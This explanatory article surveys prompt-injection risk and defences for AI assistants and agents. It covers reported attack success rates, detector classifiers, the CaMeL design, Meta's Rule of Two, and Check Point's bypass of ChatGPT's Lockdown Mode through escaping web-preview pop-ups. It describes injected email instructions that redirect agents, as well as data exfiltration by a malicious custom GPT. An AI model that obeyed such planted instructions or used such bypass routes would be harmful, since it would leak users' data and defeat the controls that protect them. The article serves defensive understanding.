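On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in its own tests, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. This means that 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. In August, the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were about 0.05% and 3.77%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports. If the tests stayed the same, indirect attacks succeeded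 about a quarter less often against GPT-6 Sol than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The indirect rate matters far more for a retrieval system, and on GPT-6 Sol it was nearly 300 times the direct rate. The direct rate for GPT-5.6 Sol may also look better than it should, because the attacks in that test came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had built to help make its models robust. According to TechRepublic, the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

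Google's Gemini 4 seems to have done well on most benchmarks. PromptArmor, the firm that attacked the legal assistant Vincent, says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but long tasks could plausibly expose some that short tests miss.

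The same model can be safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, as VentureBeat reported. The table compares results with and without additional safeguards, which are separate programs that run alongside the model:

| Model and setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
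|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, web browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |

The coding figures, from another VentureBeat report, don't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6, since the attacks may have differed. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model, largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was again in operating graphical screens, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

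The Decoder reported Opus 5's browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The zero success rate applies to the model with Auto Mode, which adds two layers of protection around it, and comes from only 129 scenarios. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of that size would still contain no breakable one about 5% of the time. Real attackers also look for scenarios that work rather than choosing them at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

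### How small failure rates add up

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 100 attempts fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.366, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 0.2% success rate measured for Opus 5, that chance is about 18%.

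Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at three numbers of attempts, which makes it possible to compare them with the formula:

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate grows more slowly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of succeeding in 60% of the situations and no chance in the other 40%. The rates would then be 4.8%, 34% and 60%, quite close to the measured ones. A company can't tell from the average which group its assistant belongs to.

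The attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. If he emails the brochure to 10,000 people whose assistants read it, a 0.2% success rate gives him about 20 victims, each of whom has seen only one suspicious email.

### Screening the retrieved text

Some of the safeguards in these tests are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as safe and malicious. A classifier can check the retrieved passages before the main model receives them, and the application can remove a suspicious passage or refuse to continue.

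Whether a sentence is an attack can depend on where it appears. "Delete all previous output" is normal advice in a manual for a disk program but suspicious in a news article. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) therefore trained a small model to read the user's question together with the retrieved text and judge whether any instructions in the text fit the question.

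A larger model wrote 5,233 examples for this, and a second one labelled them independently. Rai kept the examples the two agreed on, trained the detector on some of them and tested it on 659 others. The detector caught 99.4% of the malicious examples and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. Prompt-Guard-86M, a public detector from Meta that reads the text without the question, caught 90% but also flagged 69% of the harmless examples, many of which contained ordinary instructions.

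A harder test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in the other. Rai's detector classified both cases correctly in 75% of the pairs. The next-best system in the comparison scored 54%, and a keyword filter scored 17.5%.

Even a 2.6% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose employees ask the travel assistant 10,000 questions a day, and for ten of them it retrieves a malicious passage. The detector would catch nearly all ten, but it would also raise about 260 false alarms. If the assistant refused to answer each time, staff would soon ask for the detector to be switched off, and if it only showed warnings, they would learn to ignore the warnings.

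The results also come from examples made in the same way as the training data. When Rai tried the detector on texts from PoisonedRAG, it caught almost none, because those texts tell a false story and contain no instruction that could conflict with the question. Rai doesn't claim that the detector withstands adaptive attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to a published defence usually get past it, even when almost no attacks succeeded in its designers' tests.

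A classifier can also check what the model is about to do, instead of what it has read. An attempt to send a key file to an unknown server looks much the same however the attacker words the instruction. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

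Training and detection both depend on a model judging text correctly. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system designed to avoid that dependence. CaMeL decides what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

Suppose an employee asks the travel assistant to send the amount of the latest hotel invoice to her manager. A planning model receives only her request and a list of the available tools. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

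```python
email   = latest_email(mailbox="travel", topic="hotel invoice")
amount  = read(email, find="amount due")
manager = directory_lookup("manager of current user")
send_email(to=manager, text=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It first fetches the email. For the second line, it passes the email to a separate reading model, which has no tools and can only fill in the amount. The interpreter then finds the manager's address in the company directory and sends the message.

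If the email contains an instruction to forward all travel claims to an outside address, the reading model may well be fooled. But this model can't call a tool, and the planning model never sees the email, so the email can't add a step to the program. The attacker can influence only the value that ends up in `amount`.

Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker may still be able to change the values they use. If the employee asks the assistant to send her itinerary to the address in the hotel's email, the plan is correct, but the address comes from an outsider and may belong to a thief. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines values, the result inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. A rule could forbid sending an itinerary to an address taken from an outside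 email unless the employee confirms it. The interpreter would then stop and ask her, even if the hotel's address was genuine.

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, workplace chat and travel bookings. It measures how many of the user's tasks an agent completes and how often planted instructions achieve the attacker's goal. CaMeL solved 77% of the benchmark's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

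"Provable" means the protection follows from how the interpreter works, so it doesn't weaken when an attacker finds better wording. The proof assumes the interpreter has no bugs and the company has written suitable rules. Some information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program contacts a website once for every claim an employee has filed, the website's owner can count the claims without reading any of them.

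Some of the lost usefulness comes from tasks that no one can plan in advance. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the steps depend on the email. A system that blocks instructions from emails can't do this, and allowing them exposes it to attack again.

False data remain a problem too. If the attacker changes the invoice from €480 to €4,800, CaMeL still sends the message to the right manager, but with the wrong amount. If an employee asks for the filing deadline, the plan is to search the collection and display the answer, so CaMeL displays the ninety days from the false wiki page. A fixed plan therefore adds little for an assistant that only answers questions, because the attacker's main target is the answer. CaMeL is more valuable for agents that send messages or move money.

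Labels should help against some of the forged records that Choi and colleagues used in agent data injection. An interpreter can take the sender's name directly from the email system, so a forged email written inside another email gets the outer email's label. The reading model could still mistake the forged email for a real one and extract a false value from it.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

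Few companies use a system like CaMeL, so most must expect that an injection will sometimes succeed against their model. They can reduce the harm by applying the principle of least privilege to each task. An assistant answering a question about the travel policy doesn't need an email-sending tool, even if it needs one later to submit a claim. The application can provide the tool for that step and remove it afterwards.

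Meta turned this idea into a simple test in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes text that an attacker could have written.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of these in any one session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't work without supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from some other reliable check.

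The travel assistant has all three, because it reads hotel emails, looks up claims and can file them. The company could split it into two assistants, one that reads the mailbox and claims but can't act or load images, and another that files claims but reads only what the employee types. Each would follow the rule, but the employee would have to copy some information by hand.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C includes any change, such as cancelling a booking, while the trifecta concerns only data theft. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can already be dangerous. For example, a planted product review can make an agent with A and C buy something, even though the agent has no private data to leak.

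Counting by session leaves another gap if the assistant has a long-term memory, because a session that retrieves a poisoned note appears to involve no untrusted text. To apply the rule properly, the company would have to treat notes based on outside text as untrusted too.

Human approval works only if the person can see what will happen. In agent data injection, the agent's explanation misled the user. A better approval request would show facts that the software takes directly from the action, such as the recipient's full address or the payment amount, instead of the model's description. Frequent requests also tire people, so someone who has approved forty harmless actions in a morning is unlikely to study the next one. CaMeL has the same weakness whenever its rules make it ask the user.

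An application can limit the assistant's outgoing connections to a list of allowed addresses, so an injected instruction can't send data anywhere else. This defence doesn't require anyone to notice the attack. ReLeak showed how such a list can fail. Bing was on it and would contact other servers on Copilot's behalf, so the restriction also has to cover what permitted services do with a request. A sandbox can enforce similar limits on programs that an agent writes and runs. Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox, which security teams can audit.

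### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers such restrictions in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle very sensitive information. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the mode restricts connections to external services and limits or disables live web browsing, file downloads, Deep Research (which carries out long searches) and Agent Mode (which lets ChatGPT act on websites).

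Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving even if an injection succeeds. It doesn't make the model better at recognising injections. Users who turn it on lose several of the product's most useful features, which is presumably why the setting is optional.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in 2026. The flaw was in the feature that displays previews of web pages in the chat. ChatGPT isolated these previews from the rest of the application, but pop-up windows could escape both the isolation and Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

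In the most serious demonstration, a malicious custom GPT running in ChatGPT's desktop application sent the user's messages to the attacker's server while the conversation continued. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that the user didn't have to click or approve anything. In another demonstration, a fake ChatGPT update offered malware, but the user had to click to download it.

On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions behind the flaw. Check Point tested again and confirmed that its method no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers. The research shows what an attacker could have done but documents no mass theft of real conversations.

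Although Check Point defeated Lockdown Mode, the case still supports restricting connections. The attack didn't have to persuade the model of anything, and OpenAI could repair the fault by removing permissions. A weakness in how a model interprets English can't be repaired that way. But the restriction was only as strong as the least protected part of the application, and a user who had switched it on had no way of knowing that a preview could bypass it.

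### Is a full cure possible?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be fully prevented. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) warns against expecting a remedy like the prepared statement, which prevents SQL injection by separating commands from data, because a language model doesn't make that distinction. The NCSC therefore assumes that attackers will always be able to confuse the model to some extent. It recommends limiting the damage a successful attack can do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

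*When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) presents the same view alongside the high success rates for Opus 4.6. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and holds that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, though he calls the much better results for Opus 5 interesting.

Developers mostly avoid promising a complete fix. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. It has also compared the problem to web scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser agent was still a meaningful risk. Both companies have reported lower rates since, but neither has withdrawn its warning.

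Supporters of architectural guarantees reply that prompt injection can be cured even if models can still be fooled. Programmers stopped SQL injection with prepared statements, which set the database command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database doesn't need to recognise malicious text. CaMeL does the same with an agent's plan. A prepared statement doesn't check whether the visitor's text is true, so a customer can still enter a false address, but that isn't SQL injection. By this standard, CaMeL already prevents injected text from choosing an agent's actions, for any task that someone can plan in advance.

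This seems right, but the condition matters more for agents than it did for databases. A website's programmers know in advance nearly every kind of query they will need. People value agents largely because agents can read something unexpected and decide what to do next, and a fixed plan limits that ability. The NCSC's claim is about a model that reads trusted and untrusted text together and then acts. CaMeL avoids building such a system, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

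They would still lead a company to different decisions about an agent that has to be flexible. If the only acceptable protection is a guarantee, the company can't deploy the agent with both access to private data and a way to act. If a low enough failure rate is acceptable, the company might deploy it, depending on what can go wrong. A failure rate of 0.2% per attempt is probably safe enough for an assistant that summarises restaurant reviews, but not for an agent that pays invoices, because a thief can send 500 fake invoices and expect about one to be paid.
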